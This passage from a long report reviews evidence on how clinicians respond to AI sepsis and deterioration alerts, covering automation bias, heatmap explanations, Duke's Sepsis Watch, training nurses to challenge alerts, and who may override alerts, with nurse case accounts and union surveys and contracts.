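| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap could have seen that the model was relying on irrelevant features, but few seem to have done so.

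When predictions were biased, clinicians who saw explanations lost about two points less accuracy than those who didn't, but this difference could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a harm of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out that heatmaps help somewhat. Even a 7.2-point benefit would not have made up for the whole loss.

An explanation can also mislead by itself, because a plausible reason for a wrong answer makes the answer harder to reject. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports a randomised trial in which misleading AI-generated explanations made junior medical students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy.

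None of these experiments tested the simplest kind of explanation for an early-warning alert, such as "breathing rate up from 16 to 24 since midnight". This kind of explanation is worth including because a nurse can check it at the bedside in under a minute, unlike a heatmap. But a hospital shouldn't count it as a safeguard until it has tested whether nurses use it to reject false alerts.

### When clinicians do catch errors

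Other experiments are more encouraging. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. The doctors chose doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, saw a recommendation that they thought came from an AI system, and could then change their doses. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones from going ahead automatically. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% when doctors who asked for a senior opinion are included.

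This is probably close to the best case for spotting bad advice, because the unsafe doses were extreme by design, and the doctors had no time pressure and had been told that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients. Eye tracking, which was possible for half the group, showed that doctors looked longer at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. But they didn't look longer at the explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew, which is harder with an alert because "sepsis risk high" is seldom obviously wrong.

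People don't always tell good advice from bad this well. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When AI advice contradicted their first judgement, people rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong, about as often as the intensive care doctors rejected unsafe advice. But they also rejected it 66% of the time if it was right, whereas the doctors rejected 29% of safe advice. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the doctors' figures include advice they already agreed with. Still, a high rate of rejecting bad advice may only show that people rarely change their minds.

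Clinicians can also improve on advice without fully accepting or rejecting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care doctors difficult written cases in which an AI system often recommended a poor treatment. Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. When the advice was poor, many chose a similar but better plan, perhaps accepting the suggested fluids but changing the drugs.

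So these doctors corrected many of the system's errors. But doctors without advice chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time, and the difference from 56.3% was not statistically significant. The system may have helped the advised doctors a little by making them think again, or it may have added effort for no gain. An alert also allows less correction of this kind, because a nurse can't adjust a warning the way a doctor can adjust a dose.

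### Testing staff and algorithm together

A hospital therefore can't assume that human review will or won't correct an algorithm's errors. It also can't work out how well staff and the algorithm will perform together by testing each separately. Suppose that staff working without an algorithm would notice half of the 400 deteriorating patients in time, and that a new algorithm flags 220 of the 400. If staff act on every correct alert and still notice half of the 180 patients the algorithm misses, together they find 310.

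But suppose that tired staff act on only 70% of the correct alerts, and that they watch unflagged patients less closely and catch only a quarter of the cases the algorithm misses. They then find 154 of the flagged patients and 45 of the others, or 199 in total. That is one fewer than they would have found without the system, although the algorithm's sensitivity is 55% in both calculations.

The Ohio State researchers propose two minimum requirements, summarised in Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). Evaluations should test people and the algorithm together, and they should include cases where the algorithm does well, badly and in between. A hospital could take, say, 40 patients from its silent run, including some with false alerts and some who deteriorated with low scores, and ask nurses and doctors what they would do for each. Only half of the staff would see the scores.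 If they do worse on the misleading cases than the other half, the hospital knows which errors its staff are unlikely to catch, and it can change the display or the protocol before any patient depends on them.

The researchers who developed this test acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. It also contains far more misleading scores than a normal shift, so staff may be more suspicious than usual. The hospital should weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice.

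Berger and colleagues suggest instead that a person and the AI judge each case independently, with a second person deciding when they disagree. Across their ten datasets, this was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It was less accurate when the AI was wrong, but more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Most sepsis alerts are false, so the advantage might not carry over to a ward. A hospital could still use part of this method by having nurses record how worried they are before they see the score. Those records would also show whether the score changed their minds.

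*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* advises nurse managers to track overrides, among other things, after launch. Tracking overrides is useful only if the hospital also records whether somebody examined the patient, what they found and what happened over the next day. The hospital should review a sample of the alerts that staff acted on as well as those they rejected. It also needs to review patients who deteriorated without an alert, because those cases never appear in an override log.

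## Training clinicians to challenge alerts

A hospital that finds its nurses following misleading scores will probably respond with training. Whether the training helps depends on what the nurses practise. Learning to operate an app can help them find an alert faster, but it doesn't help them judge whether the alert is right.

| Training | What staff learn | What it can change | What it probably won't change |
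|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the tool | where alerts appear, what the colours mean, whom to call | how quickly and consistently staff respond | whether they notice a wrong alert |
| The tool's limits | which patients it wasn't built for, what data it lacks, how often it is wrong | what staff believe about a score | what they do when a wrong score looks plausible |
| Practice at disagreeing | how to judge cases with wrong scores and tell a colleague | how many errors they catch, and whether they speak up | how they handle kinds of error they never practised |

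### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system, in its emergency department in November 2018. Every hour, the system estimates each patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier alert at Duke had popped up more than 100 times a day for some patients, and that staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. Duke therefore sent the new warnings to a small team of rapid response nurses. A nurse watched the whole department on a tablet. When a patient was at high risk or already met the criteria, the nurse phoned the senior emergency doctor, who alone could decide to treat.

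In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020), the nurses got most of the training. In-person sessions covered how to diagnose and treat sepsis, a walkthrough of the app with made-up patients, and who was responsible for what. During the first two weeks after launch, project staff also trained nurses one-on-one during their shifts. The doctors, who never saw the app, heard about it in faculty meetings and by email.

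Duke also taught staff about the model's limits. On a one-page sheet based on drug labels, the team warned that nobody had trained or tested the model on intensive care patients, that its accuracy was uncertain for a second episode of sepsis in a long stay, and that its scores came with no explanation. Staff also needed to know how often it was wrong. The app showed a red card for any score above 60%, but the positive predictive value at that threshold was only 20%. A doctor who took a score of 60% to mean a 60% chance of sepsis would have greatly overestimated the risk.

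Nurses began checking the patient's chart for notes, laboratory results and vital signs before they phoned the doctor, which wasn't in the original plan. They did this mainly to prepare for the doctor's questions, but it was also the step most likely to expose a false alert, because it let them notice when a score didn't fit the patient.

To challenge an alert, a clinician has to notice a misfit and then tell someone, but the training seems to have included no practice at telling someone. Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, quotes a nurse on what she did when a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis: "I don't try to argue with them. They are the physician." She added that she was looking at a screen and hadn't seen the patient. That is a good reason for modesty, but a nurse looking at a worrying chart may still have noticed something a busy doctor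 missed.

The calls also reversed the usual hierarchy because nurses were now phoning senior doctors about a possible diagnosis, according to Royer's (2020) summary of Elish and Watkins's fieldwork report, *Repairing Innovation*. Nurses found their own ways to make this tolerable. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue such work. A training course could teach new nurses these techniques.

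### What clinicians misunderstood

Elish studied the tool while Duke was still developing it (*The Stakes of Uncertainty*, 2018). Fieldwork over the whole project included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Sendak and colleagues conclude from the observations and usage data that clinicians may have trusted the model too much at first and then adjusted.

Sandhu's interviews with seven doctors and eight nurses, which began four months after launch, show more clearly what people got wrong. Both groups said they didn't know enough to judge the model. Nurses reported that some doctors dismissed a warning because the patient's vital signs were stable, although the warning was meant to come before those signs got worse. Some doctors asked the nurse why a score was high, which the nurse couldn't know. Others worried that the calls were connected to lawsuits, and that they could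 be sued if they decided against treatment and the patient developed sepsis.

One doctor complained that every order for blood cultures was followed an hour later by a call from Sepsis Watch. The complaint was probably correct, because the system's inputs, like those of version 1 of the Epic model, included clinicians' own responses to suspected sepsis. Training should cover which inputs record these responses, so that staff can recognise an alert that adds nothing new.

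After launch, the heads of the emergency department explained the programme again because many doctors hadn't heard of it, and a committee began discussing individual cases every month. Most of the other changes were to the workflow. For example, nurses no longer had to phone a doctor who had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This was sensible because removing unnecessary calls is easier than training doctors to welcome them.

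Duke's clinicians may have learned through experience to trust the model less, but learning this way is slow. Before launch, about seven patients a day were at high risk. A nurse on a 12-hour shift would therefore see three or four red cards, and with a PPV of 20%, often none would be a true case. She might never hear about the patients the model missed. With practice cases, she could see more of the model's errors in an afternoon than in several weeks of work.

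### Practising with a tool that fails

The clearest experiment on this kind of practice comes from engineering. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed results from 23 of them. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them and missed two faults out of ten for the other half.

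Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
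| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Warning students that the system could fail did little by itself. Students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others when the system missed a second fault, but only after they had overlooked the first. On a ward, that first mistake would involve a real patient, whereas practice lets clinicians make it in a simulation.

The practice helped only with the kind of failure the students had experienced. Those who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely, but they followed the wrong diagnosis just as often. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trainees who had been given wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault. A hospital that practises only with false sepsis alerts therefore shouldn't expect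 its nurses to get better at spotting deterioration when the score is low.

About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong, but hadn't interpreted the readings correctly. Trainers therefore have to teach clinicians to interpret readings as well as check them.

The groups were small (18% is two students out of 11), and the students took the test soon after training. Faults occurred about every seven minutes, whereas a nurse may go weeks before encountering an important error. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected users more strongly than good experiences with it did, which gives the approach some further support.

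Showing trainees only a tool's successes could also encourage too much trust. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment in which the first ten suggestions were always correct, to make the supposed AI system credible. Radiologists then followed many of the later suggestions that were wrong. Duke's staff saw charts of patients whose sepsis the model had found hours before the doctors did. Such charts are useful for persuading people to try a tool, and at some meetings Duke presented the model's failures as well.

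### Trained doctors who still followed wrong advice

Less encouraging evidence comes from the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also finds that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure this. This matters on wards, where nurses always have other tasks. Training may reduce the bias without removing it, which would reconcile the review with the spacecraft experiment, where 18% of the students with the better training still overlooked each missed fault.

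*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

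Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was about 28 points if the other cases were unaffected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

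The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. Without the course, the loss might have been twice as large. The trial does show that plausible errors can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of instruction. However, it tested diagnosis, not responses to ward alerts. The doctors chose whether to look at a written recommendation, while a nurse receives an alert unprompted and can walk over to the patient to check it.

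A later trial suggests that a hospital can supplement training by changing what appears on the screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 doctors trained to use AI, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light flagged which cases to be suspicious of, so its value depends on the other models being right. A hospital could similarly show the PPV next to an alert and mark cases where the algorithm and NEWS2 disagree.

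Evidence about nurses is thinner. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* searched for literature on AI in nursing up to September 2026 and found 14 eligible sources. Only three were primary studies, none of them experiments. The seven-part bedside guide built from this literature got an average relevance score of 0.78 from 31 professionals, below the preset threshold of 0.90. *NAIL-G* (Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader curriculum, one aim of which is to make nurses more confident about raising concerns, and offers it as a basis for later testing. The Ohio State experiment is more directly relevant because it showed that nursing students follow misleading predictions, but it didn't test a way to train them not to.

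### A programme that a hospital could test

With so little evidence, a hospital has to design its own practice sessions and test whether they work. A session might use 20 cases from the silent run, with names removed.

| Score | What happened | Cases | What staff practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | the patient deteriorated | 6 | acting promptly on a correct alert |
| High | the patient did not deteriorate | 6 | checking, and explaining what doesn't fit |
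| Low | the patient deteriorated | 4 | raising a concern without an alert |
| Low | the patient did not deteriorate | 4 | continuing with routine care |

Each case would follow the same steps.

1. The nurse reads the record as it stood at the time and writes down how worried she is, from 0 to 10, and what she would do.
2. She sees the score and answers both questions again.
3. If she disagrees with the score, she tells a colleague who is playing the doctor and who sometimes pushes back.
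4. The trainer tells her what happened to the patient and goes through the evidence that was available when she decided.

If a nurse rates her worry at 7, then lowers her rating to 3 after seeing a low score, she and the trainer can look for what in the record justified the change. They will often find no reason other than the score.

Nurses need to practise speaking up, because an unspoken doubt doesn't protect the patient. For the woman who had bowel surgery, a nurse might challenge a high score by saying, "The sepsis score is high because of her pulse, but she has just walked back from the bathroom. Her temperature is normal. Can we repeat everything in 20 minutes before we draw cultures?" If the score were low, the nurse might say, "The system isn't flagging her, but her belly is hard and she looks grey. Please come now." Doctors should take part too, to learn to listen to both kinds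 of call. At Duke, the doctors who received the calls had the least preparation for them.

The trainer should give feedback on how well the nurse used the evidence, even when she turned out to be wrong. If the trainer praises only correct outcomes, trainees will learn to protect themselves from blame by acting on every alert. The trainer should also tell them that the mix of cases is artificial. Half of the high scores in this session are correct, but on a real ward the proportion may be one in five or one in ten.

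A few interruptions would make the exercise more realistic, because people monitor automation worst when they are doing something else. Each nurse should repeat the exercise with new cases every few months. Educators have begun to pair teaching about AI's limits with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a lecture for second-year medical students followed by an exercise with a chatbot.

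Training takes little staff time compared with the system itself. At four minutes per case, one session for 400 nurses takes about 530 hours of their time, plus the trainers' time. Duke estimated that its staff spent about 8,000 hours on Sepsis Watch. A hospital that sends alerts to a small specialist team, as Duke did, needs far fewer sessions than one that sends them to every ward nurse.

### How to tell whether the training works

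The hospital should randomly assign some nurses to the practice programme and others to a session of equal length on how to operate the tool and what its limits are, then give both groups the same test on cases they haven't seen. Asking nurses whether they feel more confident isn't enough, because they could feel confident about following wrong scores. If nurses on the same ward are likely to discuss the exercises, it is better to randomise whole wards rather than individual nurses. The control group can have the programme afterwards.

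The test has to measure separately how often clinicians act on false alerts, how often they reject true ones, and how often nurses let a low score reassure them about a patient who then deteriorates. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions and incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. A test that used only correct or only incorrect advice would have missed one of these effects.

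Suppose nurses currently act on 60% of false alerts and 85% of true ones. The hospital hopes to cut the first figure to 45% and wants to rule out a drop of more than 10 points in the second. If each nurse judges ten false alerts and ten true ones, and answers from the same nurse are weakly correlated (0.1), about 40 nurses in each group would give at least an 80% chance of a clear result on each question. Many hospitals could run a study of that size, and it is far easier than showing an effect on deaths.

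A good score the next day is weak evidence that the training has a lasting effect, so both groups should retake the test with new cases after about six months. If the advantage has disappeared, the hospital needs more frequent practice or a different programme. It can also check whether behaviour on the ward has changed, for example by comparing how often nurses in each group examine a patient before closing an alert.

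### Keeping the skill to work without the tool

Some of the test cases should have no score. A nurse can challenge an algorithm only if she can judge a patient without it, and she may lose that ability if she doesn't practice. Even reliable systems sometimes fail. Sepsis Watch was available for 99.34% of its six-month pilot, which still left staff without it for about 29 hours. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements*, guidance that uses an automated infusion pump as its example, lists training and exposure to maintain clinical skills among the requirements clinicians might propose, because staff must be able to take over when the system fails.

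Using the tool can also build skill. Sendak and colleagues report that Duke's rapid response nurses became experts at assessing sepsis remotely from digital records. Examining a patient is a different skill, and a nurse could improve at one while getting worse at the other. Nurses at Duke also told Sandhu that colleagues who didn't know sepsis well might rely too heavily on the model. New staff who have never worked without an algorithm are the obvious group to monitor for this.

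To detect a loss of skill, the hospital has to test its nurses without the algorithm's scores before launch and repeat the test with similar cases each year. If unaided performance falls in both the practice group and the control group, the cause is something other than the training, possibly the tool or staff turnover. A comparison with wards that don't yet have the system would help distinguish the two. Having nurses write down an assessment before they see the score may also protect the skill, because they keep using it.

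### Does teaching doubt make staff ignore true alerts?

Bahner and colleagues cite research in which a single failure sharply reduced people's trust in an automated system, and another study in which distrust of one function spread to others. Doubt can also delay action. At Duke, nurses who were unsure about a high score sometimes waited for more information to reach the record before phoning, which reduced the advance warning the model was supposed to provide.

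But the danger comes mainly from teaching people to distrust alerts in general. The table assumes 100 alerts, of which 20 are true (a PPV of 20%). The last column uses d′, which measures how well staff tell true alerts from false ones.

| | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 1.0 |
| After a general warning to be sceptical | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 1.1 |
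| After practice at telling alerts apart | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 1.5 |

The general warning spares 16 patients unnecessary treatment but leaves two sick patients without a response. Of the 18 alerts that staff have stopped acting on, 11% were true, so the warning has made care worse if a patient with an 11% risk is worth treating. Successful practice spares the same 16 patients without missing any sick ones, because staff have become better at recognising which alerts are wrong.

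These figures are invented, and real practice might produce something closer to the middle row. Two findings suggest that it doesn't have to. In the spacecraft experiment, students who had seen the aid miss faults watched for missed faults but didn't check its diagnoses any more than the other students did. (The researchers didn't report how often anyone rejected a correct diagnosis, which would have been more direct evidence.) And some of Duke's doctors said that even when they didn't trust a warning, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

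Trainers can encourage that response by teaching nurses to go and look at the patient when they doubt an alert, and by including as many true alerts as false ones in the practice cases. If trained nurses still reject clearly more true alerts than the control group in the test, the hospital should change the programme before giving it to anyone else.

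## Who may override an alert, and at what risk

A nurse who can recognize a wrong alert can protect the patient only if she can also stop the actions it triggers. Hospital leaders often say that she can. For example, David Lubarsky, chief executive of UC Davis Health, told an interviewer that doctors and nurses "will always be in charge" of decisions.

Formal permission to override an alert may be of little use in practice. Suppose the nurse looking after the woman who had bowel surgery gets a sepsis alert at two in the morning, and hospital policy lets her decline the protocol if she disagrees. She has five other patients and no time for a proper examination. The alert shows a score but no reasons. The doctor on call takes 50 minutes to ring back, and last month a manager reprimanded a colleague for skipping the protocol. She will probably follow the protocol anyway. To be able to use her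 permission, she also needs time, information, a quick way to reach someone who can decide, and protection from punishment.

Researchers have seldom studied whether nurses have these things. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 reports and points out that having a nurse at the end of a workflow doesn't prove that her review was informed, timely or independent. The review found no study that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

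### Adam Hart and the dialysis patient

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American that he was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, a sepsis flag appeared in the record system. The charge nurse told him to follow the protocol by putting her in a room immediately, taking her vital signs and starting intravenous fluids.

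When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that fluid from the usual large infusion could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. He refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid.

A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes," the judgement of its staff.

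Hart objected to the treatment, not the prediction. The article doesn't report whether the woman had sepsis, but she may well have. A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the dispute, because a correct alert would have led to the same order for fluids. The protocol needed an exception for patients on dialysis, or a rule that anyone who sees a specific danger can pause the fluids until a doctor decides.

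Hart had the information he needed because the catheter was in plain view, and he had time because he was already examining the patient. But a doctor who could make the decision was within earshot only by chance, and Hart refused before he knew whether anyone would support him. On a quiet ward at night, the same refusal could have left a woman with very low blood pressure untreated while two nurses argued.

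### Melissa Beebe and the blood test

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who also criticised the BioButton, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about a case with a different outcome. According to Becker's Hospital Review's summary, an alert flagged one of her cancer patients for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for flagged patients, that she needed a physician's approval to override it, and that she could be disciplined if she was wrong. She drew his blood, although she thought that doing so put him at risk of infection and added to his costs, and the test came back negative.

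UC Davis told the Journal that the protocol is recommended, not required, and that a nurse who feels strongly that it doesn't make sense for a patient should use her judgement and contact the physician. The hospital said it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

These accounts contradict each other on whether Beebe had to follow the protocol. The written policy could settle what the hospital intended, but Beebe acted on the rules as she understood them, and nurses who believe a recommended protocol is compulsory will treat it that way. In both accounts the nurse calls a physician, so her authority depended on how quickly one would answer. The exception for blatant violations offers limited reassurance, because a decision not to test a cancer patient can look like a blatant violation once he has died of sepsis.

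The negative result doesn't prove Beebe was right to want to skip the test. A false alert is plausible because leukaemia can distort the white cell count, one of the SIRS criteria. But leukaemia also weakens the immune system, which makes a missed infection more dangerous, and no single test rules out sepsis. A doctor who knew everything Beebe knew could reasonably have wanted the blood drawn.

The threat of discipline can change what nurses do even if the hospital never carries it out. Suppose a nurse is 95% sure that an alert is false. Nobody will blame her for an unnecessary test if she follows it, but if she overrides it, she has a 1 in 20 chance of missing sepsis and perhaps losing her job. She will probably follow the alert, even if she thinks overriding it would be better for the patient.

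Neither case shows how often nurses are right. Hart and Beebe described disputes in which they thought they had been proved right, and a nurse who wrongly refused treatment has little reason to tell a reporter. If a hospital's nurses rejected 1,000 alerts in a year and were right about 950 of them, they could supply 950 stories like these, but 50 patients would still have missed treatment they needed.

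### What the union's survey measured

The most widely quoted figures on override rights come from a survey by National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, which received more than 2,300 responses between January 18 and March 4, 2024. Among nurses whose hospitals used a score to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they couldn't modify it to reflect their own judgement. Among those whose hospitals used devices that captured images or sound to assess things like pain and wounds, 29% said they couldn't change the software's assessment.

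The union gives no response rate and doesn't explain how it chose the nurses. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* puts the union's membership at more than 225,000, so the respondents are about 1% of members. The union was also calling for an immediate pause on new AI in health care, and nurses who had trouble with such tools were probably more likely to answer. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across US hospitals.

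The questions also covered changing a score, which is different from overriding an alert. A nurse who disagrees with a NEWS2 total can't change it, and shouldn't be able to, because the next shift needs to know what the score was. She does need to be able to decline the action the score triggers and record why. A nurse could truthfully answer that she can't modify the score and still have full authority over the patient's care.

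Some retellings lose this distinction. Nogueira and Gleason, in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, write that most nurses "can't override the algorithm", but both of the union's figures are below half. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, report that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. They cite the union's survey and the Scientific American article for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

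In an earlier survey, the union asked nurses more directly about overriding. Of 1,042 respondents, 24% said AI had prompted them to make care or staffing choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Becker's reports that 17% of this group could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. So about 16% of all respondents had received a prompt they thought was bad for patients and could not override it on their own. This survey probably has the same sampling problems, but it suggests that Beebe's understanding of her position was not unusual among union nurses.

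### Four ways to divide the authority

A hospital can't eliminate errors by moving the right to override from one person to another, but it can change who suffers from them.

| What follows an alert | Who bears the cost of a false alert | Who bears the cost when staff reject a true alert |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse must assess the patient | the nurse, who loses time, and her other patients | the patient, and the nurse, who may get the blame |
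| Treatment starts unless someone stops it | the patient, who gets unnecessary treatment | the patient, and whoever stopped the treatment |
| A remote nurse screens the alert first | mainly the remote team | the patient, whose ward may never hear of the alert |
| Nurse and physician must both agree to stand down | the patient, if the physician disagrees or is slow to answer, and the physician, who loses time | the patient, with the blame shared |

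The first design, a compulsory assessment, is the least restrictive because the nurse can still conclude that nothing is wrong. NEWS2 works this way at its lower levels.

The second design, treatment by default, suits emergencies in which delay is worse than a little unnecessary treatment. Hart's emergency department seems to have worked this way. American Nurse Today (2017) describes a hospital whose sepsis policy let nurses start treatment from the bundle on their own initiative. This gives nurses authority to start treatment but not to stop it, so the policy also needs to specify who can stop a treatment once it has begun.

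With remote screening, ward staff never see many of the false alerts. A remote nurse can read the whole record without interruption but can't see a dialysis catheter or a grey face. The hospital also has to decide what happens when the remote and ward nurses disagree. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) adopted a variant in which a specialist team takes over the treatment. According to VUMC (2024), ward nurses and doctors see sepsis alerts from the emergency department in a sidebar for 12 hours "for visibility only", while the critical care outreach team is responsible for completing the sepsis bundle. A ward nurse who objects therefore has to know how to reach that team.

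The fourth design requires two people to agree to override an alert, which is how Beebe understood the rule at UC Davis. It protects patients from one person's mistake, but the burden is reasonable only if the second person answers the phone. Suppose a ward gets 200 alerts, of which 40 are true. The nurses want to override 100 of them, including 4 true ones. When asked in time, the physician agrees to override 2 of the 4 true alerts and 80 of the 96 false ones. Staff follow the protocol for every alert that has not been overridden.

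| Rule | Patients with sepsis left untreated | Patients without sepsis treated |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse decides alone | 4 | 64 |
| Physician must agree, and always answers in time | 2 | 80 |
| Physician must agree, and answers in time half the time | 1 | 120 |
| Nobody may override | 0 | 160 |

When the physician always answers, the second signature leads to 18 extra patients being treated, of whom 2 (11%) have sepsis. When the physician answers half the time, it leads to 59 extra patients being treated, of whom 3 (5%) have sepsis. A 5% chance of sepsis may justify a blood test but probably not a large infusion for someone whose kidneys have failed, so the same rule can be right for one step of a protocol and wrong for another.

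### The compulsory check at Kaiser

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse and rapid response team member at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, objects even to the mildest design. He told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one. This takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. In its union magazine, National Nurses United (2024) quotes him as saying that he can spend close to an hour on false alerts. He has to call the attending physician, and they both write a report. He finds the sickest patients by asking the ward nurses whether they are worried about anyone.

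Kaiser told Scientific American in a statement that its AI tools are meant to support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously. Staff do control the treatment, but this doesn't quite answer Mitchell's complaint that under the policy they can't decide whether to spend time on the check.

However, if his estimate of one false alert for every true one is right, this system produces far fewer false alerts than most sepsis systems, which produce four or more for every true one. It appears to be the Advance Alert Monitor, and mortality was lower with it in Kaiser's staged comparison. The compulsory response may be part of the reason, because nurses who could skip checks when they doubted an alert would sometimes skip one that the patient needed.

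The phone call and the two reports seem to take up much of the hour. As a compromise, Kaiser could keep the bedside check but let the nurse close a false alert with a one-line reason, calling the physician only if she finds something or is unsure. A rapid response nurse who is already with a sicker patient should also be able to pass the check to someone else. That would override the timing of the check, with little risk that nobody sees the flagged patient.

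### What nurses' contracts promise

US nurses have begun to negotiate clauses on AI in their union contracts. Most of these clauses give nurses a say in which tools a hospital buys, and few deal with what happens when a nurse disagrees with an alert.

Mission Hospital in North Carolina agreed in 2024 not to use AI without union approval, according to the union. The hospital didn't respond to Healthcare Brew's request for comment. That year, nurses at 17 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare won a say in how the company introduces new technology, according to the union's announcement, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*. At Northwell's South Shore University Hospital in New York, nurses can review AI before the hospital introduces it, writes Kane, who heads the state nurses' association.

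The University of California contract, which also covers UC Davis, is the most relevant to Beebe's case. Morris (2025), in *UC nurses ratify new four-year contract*, reports that it covers 25,000 nurses and guarantees them a central role in selecting, designing and validating new technology, including AI. A nurse who helped to validate a sepsis alert could insist on testing it on leukaemia patients before launch. But this role gives the nurse on duty no new authority after the alert fires. Her protection from punishment comes from other parts of the contract, which the University of California lists as separate articles on discipline, grievances and arbitration. The California Nurses Association's summary, *Tentative Agreement Reached*, adds that all per diem nurses (who work by the day) now have "just cause" rights, so the employer needs a good reason to discipline them. This could help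 a nurse who overrides an alert, but she would have to argue her case after the hospital had punished her.

Other contracts mention clinical judgement directly. Local News Matters (2025) reports that, according to the union, new contracts at Stanford and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital mean technology "cannot supplant" nurses' judgement. The World Socialist Web Site (2025) quotes softer wording: technology "should not limit a Nurse's exercise of clinical judgment". The site, which is hostile to the union's leaders, objects that the contract contains no enforceable protection. The objection is fair for the quoted sentence, which doesn't specify who decides in a dispute or what a nurse can do if a manager ignores her.

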